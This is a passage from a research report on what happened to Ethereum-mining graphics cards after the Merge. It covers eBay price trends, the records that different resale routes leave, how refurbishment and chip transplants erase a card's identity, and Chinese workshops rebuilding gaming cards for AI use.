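Most of the fall in graphics card prices came before the Merge, although people often credit the Merge with ending the boom's high prices. An RTX 3080 cost $1,783 on eBay in December 2021 and $609 in the first two weeks of September 2022. Its lowest monthly average that year was $562, in October. So 96% of the fall from December to October came before the Merge. The figure for the RTX 3090 is also 96%.

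The crypto crash explains much of the earlier fall. Ether and the RTX 3080 each lost about two-thirds of their value between early December and the Merge. Tom's Hardware observed that card prices generally follow cryptocurrency prices, with a delay and smaller swings. The RTX 3090's price fell roughly in line with what the card could earn from mining. At the eBay price in December 2021, it needed at least 486 days of mining to pay for itself. In July 2022, after the card's price had fallen by 64%, Tom's Hardware put the figure at about 500 days.

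The shortage was ending too. By April, shops had more new cards in stock, sometimes for less than eBay sellers were asking. In June a new card cost only 13% more than one on eBay, so buyers had little reason to pay a scalper.

The approaching Merge must have contributed to the fall, though it's hard to say how much. People in the trade knew it was coming, though the date kept slipping, and a card that needs 500 days to pay for itself is a poor purchase when mining may stop within months. The RX 5700 XT lost 21% of its price in the first two weeks of September, compared with about 7% for the newer generation as a whole. That could reflect miners selling before the Merge, or buyers expecting them to.

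To see what happened just after the Merge, one can subtract the figures for the first two weeks from those for the whole of September. The average price then works out as follows:

| Model | 1–14 September | 15–30 September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $897 | $808 | −10% |
| RTX 3080 | $609 | $576 | −5% |
| RTX 3070 | $430 | $399 | −7% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $390 | $340 | −13% |

These falls are about as large as in an ordinary month that year, but they took only two weeks. The RTX 40 announcement caused part of the drop. According to Tom's Hardware, a lot of September's price drop came shortly after it. The Merge and the announcement were only five days apart, so the monthly tables can't separate their effects. The Merge's own immediate effect was therefore probably a few percent, and at most about 10% for typical models.

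In November, prices rose 6% for the RTX 3080 and 7% for the RTX 3090, while most cheaper AMD cards and most older cards kept getting cheaper. This puzzled Walton, and Tom's Hardware offered possible reasons. Shops might have raised prices so that they could advertise bigger discounts on Black Friday. Demand was also strong, since nearly every decent offer sold out, and the surplus of the most expensive RTX 30 cards might have run out.

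The new generation of cards probably helped as well. The RTX 4090 came out on 12 October, and scalpers sold 1,139 of them on eBay that month at an average of $2,333. The RTX 4080 followed in November at around $1,500. The shop price of a new RTX 3090 rose from $950 to $1,250 between Walton's September and October tables. Someone who wanted a fast card could still get an RTX 3090 on eBay for $812, which was now cheap by comparison.

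The number of sales helps to distinguish between these explanations. eBay sales of the RTX 3080 rose 5% from October to November even as its price rose, which suggests that more people wanted one. RTX 3090 sales fell 7% as its price rose, so there may have been fewer on offer. Neither result looks like miners selling off cards at any price. By January the RTX 3080 had fallen back to $588, but tracked sales also fell that month, to 16,697, so there was no delayed flood either.

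### Where the other cards could have gone

Some miners had sold cards before the Merge. Tom's Hardware wrote in early June that many miners appeared to be clearing out their stock, and the fall in Ethereum's hashrate over the summer was equivalent to more than four million cards. But tracked eBay sales fell from 16,561 in April to 13,443 in May and stayed near that level or below all summer. They totaled about 51,000 from May to August, or about 1.3% of four million, so if miners sold most of those cards, they did so somewhere else.

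Some of the cards may have been sold in China. In June 2022, during the crypto crash, sellers there listed large numbers of RTX 30 cards on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace similar to eBay. Liu reported in *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523* that the sellers included scalpers and internet café owners as well as miners. Some miners also auctioned cards by live video. RTX 3060 Ti cards sold for $300 to $350 at these auctions, when the average on eBay was $461. The eBay average didn't fall into that range until October.

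Prices on Xianyu itself were less reliable. Several listings offered an RTX 3080 for 3,500 yuan, or about $523, but some sellers used fake prices to attract buyers and actually wanted $600 to $750. The eBay average of $728 was within that range.

These auctions are good evidence that miners were selling, but weak evidence of how many cards they sold. Liu relied on posts on Twitter and the Chinese site Baidu, and gave no total. Szewczyk's *Miners are dumping GPUs via livestreamed auctions* repeated the same posts, so it doesn't independently confirm Liu's article. Both articles appeared three months before the Merge, so the auctions can't show what miners did after it. Szewczyk added one example from Australia, where somebody on a local technology forum sold 19 RX 6700 XT cards for about $303 each. That was a quarter less than the eBay price, and the sale does not appear in any eBay table.

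Sales on Facebook Marketplace are just as hard to count. Buyers and sellers often meet in person and pay in cash, and the site has no public record of completed sales like eBay's. Walton admitted in Tom's Hardware that he had no good way of tracking other resellers. One person can sell many cards on Marketplace. Ferreira (2026), in *Canadian scalper places 40+ Nvidia RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace*, described a seller who asked more than $6,600 apiece for new top-end gaming cards and reportedly sold them all quite quickly. Those cards had nothing to do with Ethereum, but a miner with 40 old ones could have sold them the same way.

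Large farms had even less reason to use eBay. Selling a thousand cards individually means shipping a thousand parcels and handling many complaints, and eBay takes about a seventh of the price. A farm could instead sell all its cards to a dealer such as Bitpro. These cards would appear in the tables only if the dealer later sold them individually on eBay.

The remaining explanation is that owners kept their cards, as some miners had planned to do. Nobody has measured how many cards were kept and how many were sold elsewhere, but eBay's prices provide some indirect evidence. If miners had sold millions of cards on other markets in the autumn of 2022, prices on those markets should have collapsed, and dealers would have bought the cheap cards and resold them on eBay until its prices fell too. Instead, eBay prices levelled off in October and rose in November. Customs duties and postage limit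 this kind of trade, so China could have had a glut that barely affected eBay. But a sudden sell-off of millions of cards in North America and Europe seems unlikely. Probably many owners sold gradually and many others kept their cards into 2023.

Slow selling would also match what happened after an earlier crash. The RX 570, an AMD card that launched at $160, cost well over $400 during the mining boom of 2017. When mining income collapsed, its price fell to $120 and stayed there for two years. According to Tom's Hardware, the supply lasted until the next boom began in late 2020.

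### Used cards in late 2026

Anyone who stored cards in 2022 can now sell them in a much better market. Memory chips are scarce, and every graphics card needs several. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blamed rising memory costs and a lack of discounts for the high price of new cards in August. By the last quarter of the year, prices had risen 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026).

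Used prices have risen more slowly. *Used graphics card prices rise 5.7% on eBay* (Murtaza, 2026) reported that increase over the six weeks to September. The RTX 5080 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX gained 27%, but both came out after the Merge, so the figures don't show how much the typical mining card gained. *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (Peachey, 2026) told owners that the memory shortage could make an old card a goldmine.

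The RTX 3060 better shows what has happened to cards from the Ethereum boom. It first went on sale in 2021, and the 12-gigabyte version returned to shops in 2026. Two months later its price had risen by 45% to nearly $500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Resurrected RTX 3060 12GB price jumps 45%*. In October 2022 the average RTX 3060 on eBay sold for $286. Used cards normally cost less than new ones, but today's owners could ask for considerably more than in 2022 and still undercut the shops.

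Even older models still find buyers. *5 Nvidia GPUs That Are Still Worth Buying Used In 2026* (Shahzad, 2026) includes the GTX 1080 Ti, a 2017 card with enough memory to have mined ether until the Merge.

Higher prices should bring some hoarded cards onto the market, but some owners can now earn money by mining Pearl with them, and others may keep them because they expect prices to rise further. Cards that miners sold in 2022 can also come up for sale again, since a gamer who bought an RTX 3060 then may now be able to sell it at a profit. A used card on eBay in late 2026 could have had several owners, and a buyer couldn't tell how many from its model or price.

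## What record does a resale leave?

The shop that sold a new card in 2021 may still have the order, with the buyer's name and address. When the owner sells that card, nobody has to tell the shop, the board maker or Nvidia. Any later record has to come from the resale, and its quality depends mostly on how the owner sells the card.

The table lists five common routes. It describes ordinary habits, and individual firms differ.

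| Route | People on record | Serial number on record | How long the record lasts | Who may lawfully get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale on a platform, with shipping | Seller, buyer, delivery address, payment accounts | Rarely, unless it shows in a photo | The platform decides, within tax and privacy law | The two parties; police and courts by legal order; tax authorities |
| Local cash sale | Often nobody, perhaps two account names and some messages | No | Until someone deletes the messages | Police and courts, if messages exist |
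| Bulk sale to a dealer | Two businesses, on an invoice | Sometimes, in an attached list | As long as tax law requires accounts, usually several years | Tax auditors; police and courts by legal order |
| Liquidation auction | The failed company and the winning bidder | Usually just a lot, such as "500 graphics cards" | Several years at the auction house, often longer in court files | Anyone, if the papers are in a public court file |
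| Trade-in at a shop | The customer who hands in the card | Often, because the shop checks what it is buying | Several years; local law may set a minimum | Police, sometimes without a court order; courts; tax auditors |

A cash sale leaves the fewest records. If the buyer and seller met through Facebook Marketplace, Facebook may still have their messages, but it can't tell whether they completed the sale.

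An auction can leave a good record. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, court rules ordinarily require a statement of what was sold, for how much and to whom. Anyone can look up that statement, which isn't possible for the other four routes. But the buyer of 500 cards at an auction is probably a dealer who will resell them.

None of these records shows where a card is being used. The delivery address comes closest, but it has the same weakness as the delivery address on a first-sale record.

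### An American law about sellers of new goods

In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to find out who their larger sellers are. The law, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, took effect on 27 June 2023, nine months after the Merge. It covers anyone who, within 12 months, makes at least 200 sales of "new or unused consumer products" on a marketplace and takes in at least $5,000. Sales count only if the marketplace processes the payment.

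Within ten days of reaching that level, the seller must provide a name, a bank account, a tax number, an email address and a phone number. The marketplace then has ten days to verify them. Once the seller's revenue reaches $20,000 a year, the marketplace must also show buyers the seller's name, address and contact details. People who sell from home can ask the marketplace to show only their state and country.

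The Act counts only sales of new or unused products, and an ex-mining card is neither. A miner could therefore sell a thousand of them on eBay without becoming a "high-volume" seller, while a scalper who sold 200 sealed cards would qualify. Nvidia's CMP cards, which were made for mining farms, might not count even when new, because the law covers only products that people normally use for personal, family or household purposes.

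The limit to new goods makes more sense given the law's purpose. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, Congress wanted to deter criminals from selling stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods online. A gang that robs shops has mostly unopened boxes to sell. Investigators need the seller's name to catch it, so the Act does not require marketplaces to record buyers or serial numbers. It also sets no period for keeping the data.

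Marketplaces may not use data that they collected solely to comply with the Act for any other purpose, unless another law requires it. So a researcher mapping graphics cards could not just ask for the files, though police with a court order could probably get them.

Marketplaces often know more about their sellers than the Act requires. The FTC calls the requirements "a floor, not a ceiling" in its advice to sellers. eBay's help page *The INFORM Consumers Act* tells sellers that they already provided most of the required information when they signed up. eBay can therefore probably identify a miner who sells a thousand used cards, even though the Act doesn't require it to.

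A marketplace that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $50,120 per violation. The FTC has brought its first case, according to the law-firm article *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*.

### Tax reports in the United States

Marketplaces and payment apps must report their larger sellers, including those who sell used goods, to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 1099-K. The IRS's *Instructions for Form 1099-K* (2026) require a report only if a seller receives more than $20,000 in a calendar year and makes more than 200 transactions.

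For graphics cards, the number of transactions is the harder condition to meet. The average RTX 3080 sold for $562 on eBay in October 2022, so a miner selling them one by one would have passed $20,000 with the 36th card. The marketplace wouldn't have had to file a form until the 201st sale, after about $113,000 in sales. A farm that sold a thousand cards in ten lots of a hundred would have made only ten transactions, too few to require a form.

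Congress nearly created a much fuller record. A 2021 law, the American Rescue Plan Act, lowered the reporting threshold to $600 with no minimum number of sales, so a miner who sold two RTX 3080s would have been over it. But the IRS kept postponing the change, according to its *Reporting requirements*. In an earlier edition of its *General Instructions for Certain Information Returns*, it still planned to require reports above $2,500 for 2025 and above $600 from 2026. Congress then restored the old threshold retroactively in 2025, as the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025) explains. Some states have lower thresholds.

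If a dealer accepts credit cards directly, even a one-cent payment is reportable. The IRS is therefore likely to know about a used graphics card dealer with a website, though a mining farm that sells to the dealer by bank transfer need not appear in any such report.

The form gives the seller's identity and total receipts for the year. It does not list the goods, and buyers do not get one for their purchases. Foreign sellers are often missing too, because a payment company may not have to report someone it has documented as foreign. These limits are reasonable for a form meant to help people pay the right tax, which is the purpose the FAQs give. US law also keeps tax information confidential, with exceptions such as a court order in a criminal investigation.

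Companies that file these forms should generally keep copies for at least three years after the due date, or four if they withheld tax, according to the IRS's *General Instructions for Certain Information Returns* (2026). Forms for 2022, the year of the Merge, were due in early 2023, so most filers could have thrown their copies away by the spring of 2026.

### Tax reports in Europe

The European Union's rule, known as DAC7, covers much smaller sellers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2021/514* (2021) requires a platform to report anyone who makes at least 30 sales of goods in a year or receives more than €2,000 for them, whereas an American seller has to exceed both limits. Someone who sold six used cards at €400 each would be reported, because the total is €2,400.

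The platform must collect the seller's name, home address, tax number and date of birth, or a registration number if the seller is a company. It reports to the tax authority in one member state, which passes the information to the seller's home country. Platforms must keep their records for five to ten years. Like the American form, the report identifies the seller but omits the buyer and the card's serial number.

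DAC7 does not apply to websites that only let people list or advertise goods. If a miner in Germany posts a classified ad and the buyer pays cash, nobody has to report the sale. DAC7 also covers only sellers who live in the EU, so a Chinese farm shipping cards to French gamers would not appear in the reports.

Member states applied the rules from 1 January 2023, too late to cover ex-mining cards sold in the first three and a half months after the Merge. Platforms had until the end of 2024 to finish checking sellers who had registered before the rules began.

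National tax authorities may use the information for other purposes if the law of both countries allows it. The sending country can approve a request or give the other member states a list of the purposes it allows. People investigating AI chips might therefore get access in some countries, and would need to ask first only where the list did not cover their purpose.

On 24 June 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed raising the EU's reporting threshold, which would end reporting on more than ten million sellers, "particularly private sellers of second-hand goods". According to PwC's *European Commission publishes recast of all Directives on Administrative Cooperation*, the proposal would remove the 30-sale limit and raise the €2,000 limit to €3,000. The seller with six cards would then no longer be reported. The Council must still adopt the proposal, which Digital Policy Alert's *Recast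 of the Directive on Administrative Cooperation in the field of taxation* lists as under deliberation. Until it does, the 2021 thresholds apply.

### Pawnshop rules

The laws that come closest to requiring a record of the card itself are much older than online marketplaces. Many American states and cities regulate pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers because thieves sell to them. Under California's Business and Professions Code, for example, a dealer who buys used goods with a serial number has to identify the seller, write down the number and report the purchase to a system that police can search. A graphics card normally has a serial number on a sticker, so a trade-in at a Californian shop could leave a record linking that card to the person who sold it.

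That record covers only the dealer's purchases, since police looking for stolen goods are more interested in who brought the card in than in who bought it afterwards. If the card was not stolen, nobody has a reason to look at the entry.

The rules also vary widely from place to place. Some may not cover dealers who buy by post or in bulk from another company. Mining farms sold in bulk, so dealers probably recorded their cards under these rules less often than cards that individuals traded in at shops.

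### One card, three resales

In a hypothetical case, Dana, who lives in Ohio, orders an RTX 3080 from a retail chain's website in April 2021. The retailer scans the card's serial number when packing it and saves the number with Dana's name and address, which is about as good as a first-sale record gets.

In May, Dana sells the card for $1,500 in cash to the owner of a small mining farm, whom she met through a local advertisement. This is the first gap in the record, because the shop's computer will still show Dana as the buyer. An investigator could ask her, and she might remember the man's first name. The entry in his own accounts is "12 cards, cash".

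The card mines ether for 16 months. In October 2022 the farm sells 600 cards to a dealer in Texas, who pays by bank transfer. The invoice names both companies and describes the goods as "600 used graphics cards, mixed RTX 30 series". Anyone who obtains it can follow the shipment to Texas, but the invoice has no serial numbers, so the record of Dana's card breaks a second time. The farm also had hundreds of cards that it didn't sell, and no document shows which ones it sold.

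The dealer cleans and tests the cards, and perhaps repairs a few with parts from others, which can change a card's identity. In December he sells Dana's old card on eBay to a man in Oregon. eBay has both men's names, addresses and payment details. But the card's record breaks for a third time here, because the dealer used the same photo for 40 identical cards, took the nearest one off the shelf and didn't write down its serial number. Since he sold more than 200 cards on eBay that year, the IRS receives a form with his name and total receipts.

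An investigator who starts with the shop in Ohio can trace the card only as far as Dana. One who starts with the man in Oregon can learn more, if he still has the card and lets someone read the serial number on its sticker. The board maker can look up which distributor received that card, the distributor may know which shop it went to, and the shop can identify Dana. That chain misses the farm and the dealer, although the eBay order separately leads to the dealer.

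So the records can help explain where a card came from once somebody has found it. They are much less useful for finding cards, which is what a government needs if it wants to know where they are now.

### How quickly the links run out

Repeated resale reduces the share of cards that can still be traced. If a share *r* of transfers leaves a link that an investigator can still use, and transfers are independent of one another, then the share of cards with an unbroken trail after *n* transfers is *r*ⁿ. The figures below are only an illustration, since nobody has measured *r* for graphics cards.

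| Share of transfers that leave a usable link | After 1 transfer | After 2 | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3% |

Dana's card went through three transfers after the shop sale. Even if four out of five transfers left a good link, only about half of such cards would still be traceable.

Using a single value of *r* is a simplification because the routes differ so much. If a cash sale leaves a usable link 10% of the time, a bulk sale 40% and a platform sale 80%, then the chance that a card sold once by each route has a usable link for every sale is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 3%. The cash sale lowers this chance the most. Raising the platform figure from 80% to 100% would only bring the result to 4%.

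The assumption that transfers are independent is also doubtful. Companies that keep proper invoices tend to trade with other companies that do, while people who deal in cash often do so again. Suppose half of all cards leave a usable link at every transfer, and the other half leave one 60% of the time. The average for any one transfer is still 80%, but after three transfers 61% of the cards remain traceable, compared with 51% if transfers were independent.

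If the same 20% of cards lose their trail at every transfer, the other 80% still have theirs after three transfers. If each transfer breaks the trail of a different 20% of the original cards, only 40% still have theirs. An average of 0.8 could therefore leave anywhere from 40% to 80% of cards with an unbroken trail after three transfers, and an average of 0.5 could leave anywhere from none to 50%.

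Two other problems make the outlook worse than the table suggests. Links expire as firms delete old files, so a value of *r* that was right in 2023 may be too high in 2026. The average is also a poor guide to people who are hiding something, because someone who wants to lose a card's history can do so with a single cash sale.

### When eBay knows more than the shop

However, a platform sale can leave a better record than the original shop sale did. If Dana had bought the card with cash in a shop in 2021, the receipt would have shown a model, a price and a date. If she had then sold it on eBay, the company would have had her name and bank account, the buyer's name and delivery address, and probably a tracking number and some photos. One company would have held all of this, while tracing a new card can take the cooperation of a board maker, a distributor and a retailer.

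The platform's record is also more recent. Somebody who only wants to know where a card is today needs just the record of its last sale. The multiplication in the table is then too pessimistic, because a good record of the third transfer could make up for two bad ones before it.

This works if the investigator already has a name or an order number. Police who suspect a dealer could ask eBay for the dealer's sales and get a list of delivery addresses. It also works fairly well for counting cards, because listings usually give the model. eBay could in principle work out how many RTX 3090s had gone to each region. Cards sold twice would be counted twice, though, and eBay couldn't reliably remove the duplicates without serial numbers.

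eBay's records don't work for a search that starts with one particular card. eBay can list thousands of people who bought an RTX 3080, but it normally can't tell which of them got Dana's. A shop that scans serial numbers, as hers did, has a better record for tracing a card, even though it knows less about the people. The delivery address may also be misleading, because the man in Oregon could be a reseller, or the address could belong to a company that forwards parcels abroad.

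The larger limitation of eBay sales records is that they cover so few cards. The sales that Tom's Hardware tracked around the Merge equal only about 1% of the number of cards that the Merge put out of use. If a large mining farm sold its cards to a dealer instead, the best record of the sale may be a single line on an invoice.

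## What does refurbishment do to a card's identity?

The man in Oregon who bought Dana's old card could help an investigator only because its sticker still had the serial number that the shop scanned in 2021. Dealers and repair shops do work on used cards that ranges from blowing out dust to moving the graphics chip onto a different board. Some of that work separates the serial number from the parts it originally identified.

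### What identifies a card

Four things can identify a card, or at least narrow the search:

- The serial label. Nvidia (2023) tells owners to look on the rear plate, near the bracket, for a printed number and a bar code. On most gaming cards the board maker assigns the number. Shops scan it, so it is the only identifier likely to appear in a first-sale record.
- The firmware, a small program that starts the card. Its version number helps to identify the model, but thousands of cards share the same version. Nvidia boards also have a small permanent store called the InfoROM, which holds settings and, according to Nvidia's *Device Queries*, the board's part number.
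- The board. Its layout and markings usually show who made it and for which model.
- The chip. Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, its monitoring program, describes a "globally unique immutable" number called the UUID, which appears on no physical label.

The manual does not specify where a card stores its UUID. The number is never supposed to change, so it is probably stored in the chip, in which case it would survive the chip's move to another board. The Linux kernel documentation's *Misc AMDGPU driver information* describes a similar ID for AMD cards that stays the same from machine to machine. Linux can't read one from older chips, including the chip in the RX 580, a popular mining card from 2017.

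These chip numbers are little help in identifying a card's first buyer, because a shop selling a boxed card had no reason to plug it in and record the number. It is unclear whether Nvidia or the board makers keep lists matching chip numbers to serial labels.

Software cannot always supply the serial number when a card's sticker is missing. The nvidia-smi program shows it for many professional cards, but one user in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* looked through results posted online and found only "N/A" for GeForce cards. Newer software does show a number for some GeForce cards.

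Some Nvidia cards also record the total time their driver has been loaded, which would be a good clue to past mining. A card that mined around the clock for 16 months, as Dana's did, would show about 11,700 hours. But according to the manual, only "very limited information" is available for ordinary GeForce cards, so the buyer of an RTX 3080 may not be able to see this total.

The table lists four kinds of work, starting with the one that changes least. The entries are based on where each identifier is located, not on tests of cards.

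| Work | Serial label | Firmware and stored data | Board | Chip's own number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and new thermal pads | Stays, unless it comes off | Unchanged | Same | Same |
| Cosmetic disguise | May stay, or the seller may replace it | Usually unchanged | Same | Same |
| Memory replacement | Usually stays | May change, so that the card can use the new memory | Same, with small alterations | Same |
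| Die transplant (moving the chip to a new board) | Stays with the old board or cooler | Belongs to the new board | Different | Probably the same, if it has one |

### Cleaning

A dealer who cleans a card properly removes the cooler and the dust, then replaces the thermal pads, the soft strips that carry heat from the memory chips to the cooler. This may damage a warranty sticker or mark the screws, but the card keeps its identity. Some owners use rougher methods. In *GPU miners trickery*, Sims recalls a 2022 video of a miner blasting a rack of cards with a pressure washer. This could ruin the cards and take off their labels.

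Honest refurbishing can go further than cleaning. Jimenez points out in *Oh great, crypto miners are selling repainted GPUs* that repairers commonly solder memory onto another board, but shops would then normally sell the card as "refurbished" or "renewed".

### Used cards sold as new in Brazil

In January 2023 the Brazilian YouTuber Iskandar Souza and the repair specialist Paulo Gomes published a video about RTX 3060 Ti cards from China that sellers had passed off as new. According to Club386's *GPU market takes turn for worse as unscrupulous sellers disguise mining-damaged cards*, the cards looked good from the outside, apart from minor scratches and in some cases a missing screw. But the memory chips and the base of the graphics chip had yellowed, as they can after long exposure to heat, and paint or stickers hid the original markings on some of the memory chips.

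Reports of the video disagree about the paint. HotHardware reports that a very thin tint on a Samsung memory chip flaked off under hot air and a scalpel, leaving the original lettering legible. Notebookcheck's *Cryptominers are selling used GPUs as new with repainted VRAM chips* describes realistic false lettering that did not match the codes underneath, with some codes repeated from chip to chip. Both descriptions could be right if they refer to different chips. Either kind of paint hides wear, but false lettering can also misstate the memory's maker and date.

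The painted memory chips came from batches with different manufacturing dates. Club386 took this as a sign that somebody had salvaged the chips from dead cards, so at least some of these cards may have had their memory replaced as well as disguised.

Painting a used card doesn't change the chip's number, but selling the card as new creates a second first-sale record. Club386 reported that the painted cards came in sealed boxes with apparently intact warranty stickers, and the buyer would normally get a receipt for a new card. If a miner in China had bought the same card in 2021, it would have one first-sale record there and another in the country where it was resold, so anyone adding up first sales would count it twice.

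The evidence comes from very few cards. HotHardware identifies one, which the pair bought through the online marketplace AliExpress. Club386 refers to "some cards" without giving a number. The articles all retell the same video, so they don't confirm one another. Gomes said in the video that these were his personal conclusions and that he might be wrong.

Yellow chips don't prove that a card was used for mining either. Jimenez notes that soldering can cause the same colour, and igor'sLAB adds that newer components sometimes turn yellow too. A dealer or workshop could have applied the paint just as easily as a miner, though several of the articles blamed miners.

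TecLab, another Brazilian channel, also found used cards being sold as new, under the brand AFOX. According to igor'sLAB, TecLab noticed that their resin was a different colour from the resin on the manufacturer's other cards, and examined them on a livestream so that viewers could check its work. Jimenez wrote that TecLab had found repainted cards at Brazilian shops a year before Souza's video. If that date is right, sellers were already disguising used cards while ether mining was still profitable.

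### Why AI users want more memory

An AI model runs fastest when it fits entirely in the card's memory. A language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up 13 gigabytes. That is too much for an ordinary RTX 3080 with 10 gigabytes, but it would fit on a version with 20. Miners didn't need the extra memory, because Ethereum's puzzle never used more than about 5 gigabytes.

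The ordinary RTX 3080 has ten 1-gigabyte memory chips. Hobbyists showed in September 2022 that they could replace these with 2-gigabyte chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Old RTX 3080 GPUs repurposed and modded for Chinese market*. After the swap, the serial number still leads to the right first-sale record, but that record describes a 10-gigabyte card.

In November 2023 the leaker I_Leak_VN found many 20-gigabyte RTX 3080s for sale on Xianyu and AliExpress. The AliExpress seller used the brand name Jieshuo, asked about $917 and offered a two-year warranty. Ordinary RTX 3080s had averaged $588 on eBay that January. A workshop that bought cards at that average and sold them at the asking price would have had about $330 per card for new memory, a new cooler, labour and profit.

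It isn't certain that these cards had been used for mining. Tom's Hardware noted that they had 8,704 processing cores, the same number as the 10-gigabyte RTX 3080, while the later 12-gigabyte version had 8,960. The chips therefore probably came from 10-gigabyte cards, but the core count can't show how those cards had been used. Thubron, in *Nvidia RTX 3080 ex-cryptomining cards are being turned into 20GB AI accelerators*, also calls a mining past only "likely", though the headline presents it as fact. Neither article traces any of the cards to a mine.

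Thubron also describes workshops that had upgraded RX 580s from 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory and moved the important components to different boards. Linux can't read a unique number from this card's chip, so once the old board and its label are gone, there may be nothing left to identify the individual card.

The Chinese brand Kinology also sold a 16-gigabyte card based on the RX 580 2048SP. Tom's Hardware's *5-Year-Old Radeon RX 580 2048SP Gets 16GB VRAM Upgrade* describes that model, which AMD released only in China in 2018, as essentially a renamed RX 570. Kinology's version cost 599 yuan, or about £65. Some second-hand cards cost more than that, so Club386 suspected mining leftovers in *Kinology joins the VRAM debate by slapping 16GB of memory*. AMD's standard drivers worked with the card, so its owner might never notice anything unusual.

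### Moving the chip to another board

In late 2023 a user of a Chinese web forum visited a factory that was taking apart RTX 4090s, Nvidia's top gaming card at the time. The factory was turning them into substitutes for AI chips, which US export rules had made scarce in China. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* explains that workers moved the graphics chip and memory to a new board with a different cooler. The empty boards and old coolers were sold on second-hand markets, sometimes for less than $50.

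The chip and the serial number then go to different buyers. If Dana's RTX 3080 had gone through such a factory, her serial number would have stayed on the discarded board. A repairer could buy that board and solder on a chip from another card. The shop's records would then link Dana to a chip she never owned, while her old chip would be running under another brand with a new serial number, or none.

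The factories changed the coolers to fit more cards into each server. A large gaming cooler can take up as many as four expansion slots, while a blower, which has a single fan and pushes hot air out through the end of the card, needs only two. Christopher Harper explains in *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators* that gaming coolers also release much of their heat inside the case, which is a problem when several cards run side by side. This is why workshops rebuilt the RTX 3090 too, even though it already had 24 gigabytes of memory. Changing only the cooler leaves the chip on its board, but the serial label can still disappear if it was on the old rear plate.

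Broken cards also supply parts. *Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* (Law, 2025) describes shops that salvaged working RTX 5090 chips from broken boards. When the graphics chip fails, the memory may still work. Notebookcheck mentions 48 defective cards at a German repair shop. People believed they came from a badly stored batch of mining cards, and HotHardware reports that many of the chips in this batch had physically failed.

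### Which rebuilt cards could have mined ether

By August 2026, sellers in China were offering RTX 4080s with 32 gigabytes of memory, twice the normal amount, for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,480). According to TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM spotted in China's second-hand GPU market*, the extra memory does not make the card faster but lets it run larger AI models. The article also mentions several earlier conversions, including a 22-gigabyte RTX 2080 Ti that sells for around $500 on eBay. TechSpot has reported on a 32-gigabyte RTX 5080.

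Many of these models came out too late to have mined ether on Ethereum's main network:

| Card | Normal memory | Memory after rebuilding | On sale before the Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 580 | 8 GB | 16 GB | Yes |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 GB | 22 GB | Yes |
| RTX 3080 | 10 GB | 20 GB | Yes |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 12 GB | 24 GB | Yes |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 24 GB, with a new cooler | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 48 GB | No |
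| RTX 4080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | No |
| RTX 4080 Super | 16 GB | 32 GB | No |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 32 GB | No |

A "yes" means only that a card of that model could have been used to mine ether, because gamers bought the same models too. According to TweakTown, the rebuilt RTX 4080s now look like a regular part of the second-hand market rather than one-off repairs. That may be true, but it doesn't show that workshops are converting more ex-mining cards.

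### How many cards have workshops altered?

Much of the evidence consists of online listings and leaked photos, which show that a product exists, sometimes in quantity. Club386's *This is what Chinese AI RTX 4090 looks like* argued from pictures of generic, new-looking cards that the work was more than a weekend project. That is reasonable, since somebody had to manufacture the new boards. But a photo of a full shelf can't show how many cards workshops have rebuilt, and several sellers may advertise the same stock.

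The best figure comes from a factory manager who told the Financial Times that he had overseen the dismantling of more than 4,000 Nvidia gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The newspaper put the total for all factories and workshops at thousands of cards a month. China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI* attributes that claim to two factory managers and two chip buyers.

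A factory that kept up its December pace would dismantle 48,000 cards a year, or about 0.3% of the 15 to 20 million that lost their use in the Merge. Ten such factories working only on ex-mining cards would dismantle 2 to 3% a year. The real share was probably much lower, because the RTX 4090 was the most popular card to convert. December may also have been unusually busy, since the US had tightened its export rules that October. But the trade has had almost three more years to grow, and there may be large factories that no reporter has visited.

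Most reports on repair workshops cover hardware other than ex-mining cards. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, describes about a dozen small firms that repair Nvidia's data-centre chips. One of them had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before starting a business that handles up to 500 AI chips a month, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. Even if all twelve worked at that rate, they would repair only 6,000 chips a month. There are probably far more ordinary repair shops for gaming cards, but there is no count of how many ex-mining cards they have repaired or altered.

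Workshops have altered an unknown share of ex-mining cards. Dealers have probably cleaned many of the cards they resold. Memory replacements and die transplants together have probably affected no more than a few percent of all ex-mining cards, unless the trade is much larger than reports suggest. There is no basis for even a rough estimate of how many cards sellers have disguised, because a buyer who never removes the cooler may never find out.

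## How do used cards cross borders outside official channels?

A mining farm in Canada can sell its cards to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells them to a workshop in Shenzhen, which rebuilds them and posts them to buyers in Europe. None of these businesses needs Nvidia's permission or belongs to its distribution network. News reports often call such trade "smuggling" or "the grey market", but these words cover three different things:

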